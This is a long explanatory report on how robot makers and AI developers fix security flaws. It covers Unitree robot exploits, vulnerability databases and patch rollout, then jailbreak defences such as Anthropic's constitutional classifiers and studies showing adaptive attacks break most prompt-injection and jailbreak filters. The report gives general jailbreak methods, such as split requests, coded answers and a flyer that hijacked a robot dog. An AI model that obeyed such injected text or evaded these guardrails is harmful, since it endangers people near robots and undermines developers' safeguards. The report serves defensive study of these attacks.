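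Unitree repaired the server first. Between 1 July and 6 August, according to the timeline that Paganini quotes, it added a check on who owns the robot. The Hacker News puts this fix in July and reports that the attack still works for someone whose account is linked to the target robot, or who already has its key. The new check stops strangers from obtaining keys, but a key obtained in June would still work unless Unitree replaced the keys on the robots, and none of the accounts mentions that it did. The check also doesn't prevent the attack on the chat component, because that attack never passes through Unitree's servers.

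The firmware took longer, and the dates of the accounts explain their apparent conflict. Хакер reports that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems but had not tied them to any public release. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), on the Bluetooth flaw, lists firmware up to 1.5.2 as vulnerable and mentions no fix. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* doesn't mention one either. Modern Robotics' more recent *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) credits Laflamme with the news that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that this version reportedly blocks the attack. INCIBE had last changed its entry on 28 August, before that release.

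Laflamme confirmed that the server fix stops his original demonstration, but he hasn't checked the new firmware, so the firmware fix is less well supported. Owners of a G1 EDU should still install version 1.5.5.0 or newer, and it would be wise to keep Bluetooth off where they can until somebody has tried the attack on the new version.

The press also disagrees about the reward. Paganini quotes Laflamme's timeline, in which Unitree paid $5,000 on 6 August: $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the one through the chat component. Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a “machine uprising”* also gives $5,000. Modern Robotics gives a total of $6,700 and doesn't explain the difference, which may come from a later payment or from other flaws. For these two attacks, $5,000 is the better figure. The chat attack earned the smaller reward but has the higher severity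 score. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) rates it 8.7, while the Bluetooth attack gets 7.7. Unitree's larger reward for the Bluetooth attack is easy to defend, because that attack could spread from robot to robot and needed no access to the owner's network.

### Whether Unitree repaired the Wi-Fi setup only in part

UniPwn and the Bluetooth half of UniBLEed both go through the Wi-Fi setup. Researchers confirmed UniPwn on G1 firmware up to 1.4.4, and UniBLEed, according to Хакер, affects the G1 EDU from 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. These adjacent version ranges suggest, but do not prove, that Unitree patched UniPwn badly in 1.4.5.

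Unitree improved the robots' login check at some point between the two attacks. UniPwn used keys shared by all the robots, whereas UniBLEed required the attacker to get a particular G1's key from Unitree's servers. The setup script behind the login check had changed less. According to Paganini, when the script received an overlong Wi-Fi password, it still copied the attacker's text into a configuration file without sanitizing it. This no longer gave the attacker full control directly, as it had in UniPwn, but it made the robot join a network the attacker chose. The attacker then needed the buffer overflow to gain full control. AHA! had warned of roughly this gap in 2025, saying that a better login check would leave the script as powerful as before.

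Nobody has shown that a patch failed. None of the reports identifies 1.4.5 as the release meant to fix UniPwn, and none describes an attempt to repeat the old attack on that version. The range may begin at 1.4.5 only because Laflamme had no older firmware, and the official entries cover everything up to 1.5.2. The overflow could also be in code that Unitree wrote after UniPwn. The finding of 7 October 2025 comes closest to a failed patch, but Unitree had only promised the update by then.

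The evidence that Unitree made only a partial repair is stronger for the Go2, because Laflamme states that both of his attacks used the same vulnerable code. Unitree had blocked the route without limiting what the component could do. A company under pressure might do this because blocking a route is quick and unlikely to disrupt anything for customers, while rewriting the component could break programs that owners already use. But each new route then needs its own emergency update. If the Wi-Fi script and the program runner had only the permissions they needed, undiscovered flaws would also do less damage.

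### Three other makers

In 2026, Universal Robots, which makes robot arms that work next to people in factories, had a flaw of the same type as UniPwn. A service on the robot's controller passed text from the network to the operating system without checking it. TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* gives the severity of the flaw, CVE-2026-8153, as 9.8 out of 10. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty reported it and coordinated its disclosure through CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and CERT/CC, a centre that helps researchers and makers agree on publication. Universal Robots patched the flaw in version 5.25.1 of PolyScope 5, the arm's operating system.

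Owners of these arms were told which software version fixed the flaw, unlike owners of the robots affected by UniPwn. Every version before 5.25.1 is vulnerable, so a factory can check its robots in a minute. Installing the update takes longer because someone has to stop the arm first, and TechRadar notes that the patch gives no protection until it is installed. Until then, a factory can protect itself by turning off the vulnerable service or separating the robots from office computers, since the attacker needs the service to be switched on and reachable over the network. CISA knew of no attacks at the time.

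SharkNinja could fix a flaw in its robot vacuums without changing the vacuums themselves. Each vacuum uses a digital certificate to identify itself to cloud servers that SharkNinja rents from Amazon. Modern Robotics reports that the certificates had far too many permissions. A researcher called tokay0 took the certificate from one vacuum and used it to control a second one that he had also bought. On models with the right hardware, he could see through the camera and read the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

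In 24 hours, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million vacuum serial numbers in one region of Amazon's cloud, and about 674,000 of those vacuums sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature. He did not try to control them, so 674,000 is an estimate of how many were exposed. SharkNinja fixed the flaw on its servers, and tokay0 lists it as patched on 20 July 2026. Owners didn't have to install anything, and most of them probably never heard about the flaw.

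The Vision 60 from Ghost Robotics is a heavier four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Three Spanish researchers found three flaws in version 5.5.0 of its controller app, and INCIBE published an advisory about them. According to Modern Robotics, the first flaw let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its control page without a login, watch through the cameras, steer the robot and trigger the emergency stop. The second let an intruder join the operator's session unnoticed. The third let an attacker cut off the operator and keep them from taking back control.

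This last flaw may be the most worrying of those described here, because operators rely on being able to take over when something goes wrong. INCIBE wrote in its advisory that "no solution has been reported at this time". A fix may still exist, since the agency's entry on UniBLEed also mentions none, although Unitree reportedly released one four days after the entry was last changed. But a soldier or guard with a Vision 60 has no published fixed version to ask for, and can at most keep strangers off the robot's Wi-Fi.

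### Cloud fixes and firmware fixes

| Flaw | Reported fix | Where the fix runs | Has the finder confirmed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | No release named | Robot | No; on 7 October 2025 AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not fixed it |
| Alterable updates (CVE-2026-1442) | None reported | Robot | Nothing to confirm |
| Go2, programs from the network | Blocked by 1.1.11, except on the EDU version | Robot | Yes, but the weak component remained |
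| Go2, altered programs on the phone | 1.1.13, February 2026 | Robot | No retest reported |
| UniBLEed, missing ownership check | July 2026 | Unitree's servers | Yes |
| UniBLEed, flaws in the robot | 1.5.5.0, September 2026 | Robot | No |
| Universal Robots arms | PolyScope 5.25.1 | Robot | No retest reported |
| Shark vacuums | July 2026 | SharkNinja's servers | Yes, he records it as patched |
| Vision 60 | None reported | Unclear | Nothing to confirm |

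A fix on a server can protect even robots that never go online. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) reports Unitree's statement that its robots work offline by default and connect only when the user allows it. An offline G1 can't download new firmware, and its Bluetooth may still accept messages from strangers. But the UniBLEed attacker needed access to Unitree's servers, so the ownership check there also protected robots that had never been connected.

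Whether a server fix removes a flaw depends on where the mistake was. SharkNinja's mistake was in its server permissions, so changing them removed the cause and was a patch in the strict sense. Unitree's ownership check patched the missing check but only mitigated UniBLEed as a whole, because the overflow and the careless script were still in the robot. A company may be tempted to stop after a mitigation like this, since the published demonstration no longer works and the complaints die down. Unitree, however, also released new firmware, apparently within two months.

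Firmware fixes are easier for outsiders to check than server fixes. A researcher can buy a robot, install a specific version and try the old attack, and an owner can compare the version number with a published list. A server has no version number that customers can see, and the company could accidentally undo a fix in a later change without anyone outside noticing. Testing a live service can also expose other people's robots, which is presumably why tokay0 worked with two vacuums of his own.

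Installing an older version can also undo a firmware fix. Laflamme and Ruikai put version 1.1.7 on their Go2 because they could still get in through UniPwn. They owned the robot and had good reasons, but a thief or a dishonest reseller could do the same. Makers can prevent this by blocking the installation of older versions, but that makes a faulty update harder to reverse, and a humanoid that can't keep its balance after an update is also dangerous.

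For a flaw like UniBLEed, it makes sense to fix the server first and the firmware soon after, as Unitree did. The response would have worked better if the company had also replaced any keys that might have leaked and published a notice naming the fixed version.

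## What vulnerability databases and fleet data show about repair

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of robot security flaws on 2 December 2026, built with help from VicOne. The group's first analysis found evidence of a fix for about half of the flaws specific to robots. But the analysis counts flaws rather than machines, and many robots stay vulnerable after their maker releases a fix because somebody still has to install it.

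### The Robotic Hacking Community database

The database covers publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics reports these figures from the analysis, which uses data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can use the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
| Robot flaw that works over a network without a login or any action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
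| Robot flaw with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaw that could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only eight of the 1,134 flaws require the attacker to touch the hardware. Another 229 presumably require an account or a program already on the machine.

Modern Robotics doesn't explain how the group chose its records, except that they had to be publicly disclosed. That choice can greatly change the total. Kovacs (2026), in *Maritime Coalition Launches Free Vulnerability Database for Ship and Port Systems*, describes a list of nearly 30,000 flaws, of which only 37 are in products made specifically for ships and ports. In the robot database, 255 of 1,134 records (22%) are specific to robots. VicOne itself used a much narrower count in July 2026, when it said it had tracked "more than 20" public incidents and disclosures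 over 18 months. Both counts may be right, but a buyer can't use either to judge how risky a particular robot is. A maker may have no entries because its robots are secure, or because nobody has bought one and taken it apart.

The group is also less independent than it may appear. On CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, its Robotic Hacking Village gives its organisers as the researchers behind LAB R7, VicOne's research group. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral". Competitors may well be welcome there, but VicOne sells security products for robots and benefits when robots look unsafe. That interest matters little for the first two rows of the table, because other researchers can check how an attacker reaches a flaw. It matters more for the 81 flaws that could affect physical safety. The group stresses that this number is its own analysis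 and that nobody has proven the attacks. Somebody has to make such judgements because the usual severity score has no separate measure of bodily harm, but it would be better if a group with no products to sell repeated the analysis.

### What a confirmed fix means

The analysis found no confirmed evidence of a fix for 128 of the 255 robot flaws. Some of these flaws are surely still open, but others may have a fix that the group couldn't find, because makers often repair robots without telling anyone. A repair on a company's server doesn't change the version number on the robot. A database entry can also miss a well-documented repair that came after the entry was written, as seems to have happened with INCIBE's entry on the G1.

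The format of CVE entries makes fixes harder to find. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a forum thread from 2019, one participant quotes the official CVE website's statement that entries contain no "fix information". An entry had a number, a short description and some references. Newer records often list the affected versions, but these lists can be ambiguous. A record in GCVE (2020) for the MiR100, a wheeled robot that carries loads, gives the affected version as 2.8.1.1 "and before". As with UniPwn, that doesn't show whether the next version fixed the flaw.

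A confirmed fix can also be incomplete. Unitree's firmware 1.1.11 for the Go2 blocked one attack but left the weak component in place. A database with a single field for "fixed" would probably record that flaw as fixed. Still, missing evidence is likely a more common problem than incomplete fixes, so 49.8% is best read as a rough minimum for the share of these flaws with some released fix.

For AI software, 90% of vulnerabilities have evidence of a fix. Robot makers are probably slower, since they have to test each update on machines that can fall over or hit someone. But part of the difference may be that fixes to AI software are easier to see. Much of it is open source, so anyone can see the corrected line and when it was changed, whereas most robot firmware is closed.

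The 90% figure also doesn't cover jailbreaks. "AI software" here means the programs that load, run and connect models, and their flaws are usually code flaws. If such a program mishandles a damaged model file and lets an attacker take over the computer, a developer can correct the program in an afternoon, and the database can record a fix. That fix doesn't change the model's weights, so a request that got the robot to block an emergency exit before the fix will still work afterward.

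A learned flaw could in principle get its own CVE record. VicOne can issue CVE numbers, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers a robot's perception and decision-making. It is less clear what to write under "fixed". If a new model cut a jailbreak's success rate from 90% to 20%, both "yes" and "no" would mislead the owner. The record would need to include the attack that the testers used and its success rate before and after the change.

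### The earlier Robot Vulnerability Database

Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, started a similar list years earlier. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a list to which anyone could contribute. It had more than 280 flaws, labelled open or closed, and the company gave makers 90 days before publishing a new vulnerability. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues argued that existing databases were biased and held too little information on robots. They also expected vulnerability databases to make vendors more willing to fix their products.

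In the *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* thread, a participant signing as Joe objected to creating a separate database. He argued that the existing American databases lacked robot flaws only because people hadn't submitted any. His own team had registered three that year for ROS packages. He compared the plan to the Apache project setting up a database just for its own software. Supporters of the plan replied that CVE entries left out a flaw's impact and that few robot engineers read them.

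A specialist list can record what a flaw does to a robot's movements, but it needs people to maintain it for many years. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, showed 227 open entries in Alias's list and no change to the project's files since June 2024. OpenTrain AI records a later change, on 28 May 2026, so Alias hasn't abandoned the project. An entry stays open until someone closes it, even if the flaw has been repaired. The list also includes ordinary bugs, so the 227 open entries aren't a count of unrepaired flaws.

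### Three consumer robots

In March 2026, Alias Robotics and several outside researchers published a study of three home and outdoor robots. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) report 38 flaws, 30 of which they themselves rated high or critical.

| Robot | Flaws | One possible effect | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | An attacker could send commands to other owners' mowers | None reported |
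| Hypershell X exoskeleton, which helps the wearer walk | 12 | A stranger nearby could send commands to the motors | Declined to take reports |
| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | A stranger nearby could turn off the suction while the robot is on a window | None reported |

The team gave CAI, Alias's open-source AI program for finding security flaws, only the name of each robot. CAI looked for ways to connect, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, tried working attacks. Human operators guided the process and stepped in when a test reached a maker's cloud servers, although according to the abstract CAI found the flaws "in an automated manner". Three of the findings are weaker than the rest because the team inferred two of the exoskeleton's flaws from its app without a working attack, and saw one of the window cleaner's flaws only once.

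CAI took about seven hours for all three robots, while the researchers estimate that experts would have needed 33. They acknowledge that these are not controlled measurements. The abstract claims that such work used to take months, which is hard to reconcile with both the 33-hour estimate and the one human comparison the researchers mention, in which an outside team examined the exoskeleton in about five hours and got similar results.

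AI seems to make the search for flaws faster, even if the study overstates by how much. In an earlier project, researchers at the security company IOActive took six months to find nearly 50 flaws in robots and software from several makers. One of those researchers, Lucas Apa, also worked on the 2026 study. The two projects are too different for an exact comparison. But if researchers can find flaws in an afternoon and makers still take months to fix them, the share of known flaws with a fix will fall even if makers are no slower than before.

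The makers' replies are the weakest part of the evidence. The team tried to contact all three companies, and Hypershell answered that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see this as part of a pattern of East Asian manufacturers ignoring or declining reports from abroad. But one refusal is weak evidence of a pattern, and Laflamme, a co-author of the study, had a much better experience with Unitree. The study doesn't establish whether Hookii and HOBOT fixed anything.

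The researchers also chose not to request CVE numbers for the 38 flaws. They argue that the CVE system mainly helps researchers fill out their CVs and does little to get products repaired. They also cite a backlog at the US National Vulnerability Database, where 93.4% of new entries in 2024 waited months for analysis. Mayoral-Vilches had been more hopeful about databases in 2019. His frustration is understandable after a reply like Hypershell's, but leaving out the numbers makes things worse for owners, because someone with a Hookii mower has no identifier to look up or quote when asking the shop for a repair.

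The decision can also distort the statistics. If the Robotic Hacking Community's database lacks these 38 flaws, adding them all as robot flaws without a confirmed fix would lower the share with a fix from 49.8% to 43.3%. Because a single study of three robots could shift the figure this far, small differences from one year to the next won't mean much.

Alias has a commercial interest in the study's conclusions. It develops CAI and sells a defence product called the Robot Immune System. The study recommends that makers use AI to test their robots and that products like this one evolve into AI-based defences. A European grant for a project named after the product paid for part of the work. The flaws are still credible, because any buyer can check whether one of these robots accepts commands from a stranger, but the speed claims and recommendations deserve more doubt.

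### From a released patch to a patched fleet

A database can record a flaw as fixed on the day the maker releases a patch, when hardly any robots have the patch installed. TechRadar reports that Universal Robots put the patched software for its flaw on its support site and sent an advisory to customers and integrators, the firms that build robot arms into production lines. Someone at the factory then has to read the advisory, find out which arms need the patch and arrange a time to stop them.

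Stopping a production line is expensive, so factories tend to save updates for planned maintenance. If a plant stops every six months and patches come out at random times, it installs them an average of three months after release. A window-cleaning robot is easier to take out of service, but its owner probably doesn't subscribe to security advisories.

Robots without an internet connection are safer from remote attackers but harder to patch. Staff often carry updates to them on USB drives or laptops, which can also bring in malware. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 24% of respondents named such media as a way into industrial networks, up from 15% a year earlier. A digital signature on the patch would let the robot reject an altered copy, but it wouldn't remove malware from the laptop.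 The survey covers industrial equipment in general, so the figures for robots may differ.

Plant operators used to leave obscure devices unpatched because attackers were unlikely to find them. That is riskier now, since 39% of respondents in one survey had seen automated scanning and exploitation of devices reachable from the internet, and 44% named such devices as a way in for attackers, compared with 33% in 2025. A factory that can't install a patch for several months should at least make sure nobody can reach the robot from outside.

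Some robots will never get the patch because their maker has ended support or closed down. Others, like the University of Southampton's Go2 with its unsupported ROS 2 release, depend on an outdated component. The owner can then isolate the robot from the network or stop using it. Few people will throw away an expensive machine that still works, so old robots are likely to make up a growing share of the vulnerable ones.

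### Testing safety again after an update

An update that changes a safety function needs more testing than one for the robot's phone app. Suppose a factory has checked that its robot arm slows down when a worker comes close. If an update changes the code that sets the arm's speed, the old test no longer shows that the arm will slow down in time. The factory has to repeat the test and perhaps remeasure how far the arm travels before it stops. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot and the finished installation, and its 2025 edition added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety.

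UN Regulation 156 requires a more formal version of this check from vehicle makers. Before each software update, they must assess whether it affects anything that authorities examined when they approved the vehicle type. If it does, the maker may need to get the approval extended before sending the update. This slows some urgent fixes, but a faulty brake update could hurt more people than the flaw it was meant to remove.

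Robot makers can avoid much of the extra testing by keeping the safety controller separate from everything else. A Wi-Fi fix then leaves the emergency stop code unchanged, and a short check may be enough. Makers should also release security fixes separately from new features. Otherwise, a factory might have to retest a whole production line because the patch also redesigned a menu and changed how speed is calculated.

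Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose a much faster approach: a defensive AI agent that writes, checks and installs fixes while the robot is in use. This might work for their examples, such as turning on encryption or replacing shared passwords, but they report no test of such an agent. A person should first test any change that affects movement, because an AI agent can't tell from the code alone whether a robot arm will still stop before hitting someone's hand.

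The EU's new Machinery Regulation will make it harder to treat security and safety separately. It applies from 20 January 2027 and requires that malicious interference with a machine's control system not lead to a dangerous situation, according to HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026*. A code flaw that lets an attacker swing a robot arm would then be a safety problem by law, even if nobody has exploited it.

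### Counting patched robots

The most useful measure of repair would be the installation rate, the share of affected robots that run the fixed version. If a maker fixes every flaw but only 60% of its robots get the fixes, 400 out of every 1,000 remain vulnerable. Neither Modern Robotics nor TechRadar gives this rate for the robots it describes, and the databases can't supply it because they list flaws and receive no data from the robots.

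The makers of connected robots are in a much better position to count how many of them remain unpatched. Hookii's server already kept a list of connected mowers, and the Alias team found 267 on it. If each mower also reported its firmware version, the company could check daily how many still needed a patch. The count would miss robots that never go online, which are also the hardest to update, so the maker should compare the total number of robots online with the number sold.

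After a recall, carmakers in the United States must tell the road safety regulator how many of the affected vehicles they have repaired, including when the repair is a software update. Robot makers could similarly publish how many robots have the patch for each serious flaw, say after one month and again after six. If only a third had it by then, the maker would know it had to contact owners directly or find a temporary fix on its servers.

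## Experiments on repairing the model

A maker can track a firmware patch by counting the robots that have installed it. For a learned flaw, it also has to measure how well the new version works. Researchers have run most experiments of this kind on chatbots, and they got their best results by training a filter around the model without changing the model itself.

### From a report to a release

Suppose a researcher reports that a robot agrees to block an emergency exit if the request doesn't say why. The developer first collects the reported conversation, similar ones from its logs, and the version of the model that answered. It should also save what the camera showed, since standing in front of a door is harmless in most places.

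A handful of examples is too little to train on, so the developer has another language model write variants. Some reword the request, and others apply the same trick to a different harmful task. The developer also adds harmless requests that look similar, such as "wait by the door until I come back", because otherwise the new version may refuse any order that mentions a door.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on a small set of examples. The developer can fine-tune the robot's own language model to refuse harmful requests, or fine-tune a classifier, a separate model that estimates how likely a request or reply is to be harmful. A classifier used this way is called a guardrail. Training it doesn't change the weights of the robot's model, so harmless orders that get through should still produce the same code as before.

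The developer then tests the new version on jailbreaks that were kept out of the training. It also counts false refusals, which are harmless requests that the new version refuses, and looks for regressions, which are tasks that worked before the change and now fail. A classifier gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. A stricter threshold blocks more jailbreaks but also more harmless requests. If the results are acceptable, the developer releases the new version.

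A company could quickly block the exact sentence in the report, but that would stop only people who copy it. A classifier trained on variants of the sentence can reject many more requests, but the model behind it can still plan how to block the exit, so a request that gets past the classifier will work as it did before. Removing the behaviour would require a model that never writes such a plan, however someone asks. Nobody has shown that fine-tuning can produce such a model, and there are theoretical reasons to doubt it.

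According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) found jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the model's launch. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and mitigated them, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

### Fast repair from a single example

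Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers stop waiting for a perfect defence and get better at reacting to attacks. They showed each defence a few successful examples of each of six kinds of jailbreak. They then measured the attack success rate on new examples of the same kinds and on altered versions that the defence had not seen. A language model wrote 1,000 variants for each kind. The attacks targeted GPT-4o and two smaller open models.

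A fine-tuned classifier that checked incoming requests did best. After training on one example of each kind of attack, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the same kinds of attack and by 93.6% for altered versions. Much of the gain came from also training on generated variants of the examples. Without these variants, the classifier let through about 12% of attacks on average, compared with about 1.3% when it had all of them. This is encouraging for developers because generating more variants takes only computing time, while collecting more real examples means waiting for more attacks.

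Peng and colleagues also tested a much simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns to search for in each request. With one example of each kind of attack, the patterns cut successful attacks of the same kinds more than 15-fold, but they did clearly worse on the altered versions. Using them is close to just blocking the reported sentence, though a maker might still do so for the first day or two while it trains something better.

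All five defences in the study refused more harmless requests than the original system. The increase was smallest for the fine-tuned classifier, but the test may understate it. The researchers took the classifier's harmless training examples from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, which they also used to measure false refusals. They acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adjusted to that collection. A robot maker would have to repeat the test with its own customers' orders.

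The researchers chose the altered versions in advance, so the attackers in this study didn't adapt to the repair. The researchers also assumed that the developer learns about a successful jailbreak soon after it happens. This is plausible for a cloud service with good logs, but someone who privately gets a robot to do something harmful is unlikely to report it.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built classifiers that should stop many jailbreaks before anyone reports them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model turned the list into training examples, which the team then translated, reworded and disguised in the style of known jailbreaks. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the reply as the model writes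 it and can stop it partway. The design also suits repairs, because developers can add a newly discovered kind of attack to the list and generate new examples.

The first test of the prototype looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions on a subject. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a method that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic couldn't have sold it.

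An improved version was much more practical. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They needed 23.7% more computing and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase small enough to be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues note that false refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. A robot maker can similarly expect more false refusals of orders that resemble forbidden ones, such as "follow that person" said by someone who needs help carrying boxes.

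In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack its classifiers for a week. No one got answers to all eight of the challenge's questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic didn't change the classifiers during the week, so the results don't show how well it could have repaired them.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each part of the system contributed, using a sample of prompts from their first test. A model without any safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and one with safety training to about 14%. Adding the classifier for requests lowered this to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The classifiers clearly accounted for most of the reduction, although this comparison probably understates the value of the safety training. The participants were attacking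 a model that already had it, so they tended to keep the prompts that got past it.

One apparent universal jailbreak in the first test turned out to be a code flaw. The server kept sending text, up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), after the classifier had flagged it. A programmer could fix that with an ordinary code change. A robot with a guardrail needs to be checked for the same kind of flaw, because a correct warning is useless if the arm finishes its movement before the warning takes effect.

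### The 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could split a harmful request into parts that looked harmless, or get the model to answer in coded language that made sense only next to the question. The new classifier therefore reads the question and the answer together. This took more computation, so the team added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the stronger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes.

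| System | Extra computing, compared with the older design | Serious flaws found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| With a cheap first check | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A flaw counted as serious if a single method got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

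Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model, which is an impressive saving. The same summary claims an 87% drop in false refusals, which is correct relative to the 2025 rate of 0.38%. But the older design in the table had a false refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design, and the final step raised the rate from 0.036% to 0.050%.

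It is less certain how much safer the final version is. If it were as weak as the version before it, testers would find an average of 1.7 serious flaws in 198,000 attempts, and would find at most one about half the time. Even if it were as weak as the older design, they would have about a 12% chance of finding at most one. These estimates assume that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, which isn't true of real attacks, and the teams guarded different models. Even so, one flaw is too little evidence to rank the last two versions.

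The results also depend on who does the testing. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the version whose first check takes little compute, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, with a lot of effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems", without naming them in its short notice.

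### Attackers who adapt

An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly so that an image classifier mistakes it for something else. Many published defences against adversarial examples looked strong until somebody designed an attack specifically for them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, cite Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) among those who broke defences from leading conferences, often with variants of simple, known attacks. They argue that people who defend language models have forgotten the need to test defences against attacks designed for them, and mostly use fixed lists of old jailbreaks instead.

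Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then attacked 12 published defences. Some protect against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the model reads, much like the flyer that made VicOne's robot dog punch. The table gives the attack success rate for 11 of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
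|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Extra instructions to the model | Above 95% |
| RPO | An automatically improved instruction | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate filter | Above 90% |
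| PIGuard | A separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | Running the model twice and comparing its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The twelfth, Data Sentinel, also failed, in a test that measured accuracy on the attacker's task. The researchers used different tests for different defences, so 71% doesn't prove that PIGuard is better than the rest.

The three defences that train the model matter most for a maker that wants to retrain its robot's model. MetaSecAlign had let through only 2% of a fixed list of attacks, but 96% got through once the attackers adapted. Circuit Breakers is the most ambitious of the three because it tries to remove the model's ability to produce harmful output. Nasr and colleagues attribute these failures to training on a fixed collection of attacks, which leaves the model weak against attacks outside it. In image research, the training that worked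 kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model, and it helped only against the kinds of attack it included. A company that fine-tunes its model once on a researcher's report does far less than this.

People were better attackers than programs. More than 500 took part in an online contest. On a selected set of defences and tasks, they succeeded as a group in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. A maker that tests its repair only with software will therefore miss some of the ways around it.

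The study's conditions favoured the attackers. Nasr and colleagues allowed large amounts of computing and often let the attacking program see the filter's score after each attempt, a score no robot would reveal. They tested whether someone could break a defence but did not try to measure the resources needed. Anthropic's classifiers were not among the 12 defences tested, and most of the filters that were tested are small models that would probably be easier to fool. The study therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's system would also fail nine times out of ten.

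It does weaken the results from Peng's team, whose attackers never adapted. Anthropic's tests are better evidence, because the company described its system to the participants and paid them to get around it. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. A robot dog in a shopping centre will meet many such attackers, and most will give up after a few refusals.

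### How long experts need

If every defence can fail, a maker needs to know how much work it takes to break one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 gives the best public figures. The institute's experts got around the safeguards of every system they tested, but some harmful requests took 40 times as much effort on one model as on another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by institute member Davies (2025), gives the times as about 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute again found a universal jailbreak in a later test, and that it worked for all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided.

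Seven hours is a real improvement, but it won't stop a determined person. The gains also depend on the subject. Davies reports that a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, because companies had focused on a few kinds of request. Orders to a robot are probably not among them, so a jailbreak that takes hours for questions about viruses may take only minutes, on the same model, for an order to drive a cart into a shelf.

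Companies also differ in how well their models resist jailbreaks. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost varied more than a hundredfold, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were the most resistant, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000. The institute's repeated successes against GPT-5.6 may be consistent with this result, because OpenAI had mitigated the reported attacks before the launch and the institute's experts may have had more time or better access. Robot makers therefore have good reason to compare providers before choosing one.

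### One hundred attempts at 4.4%

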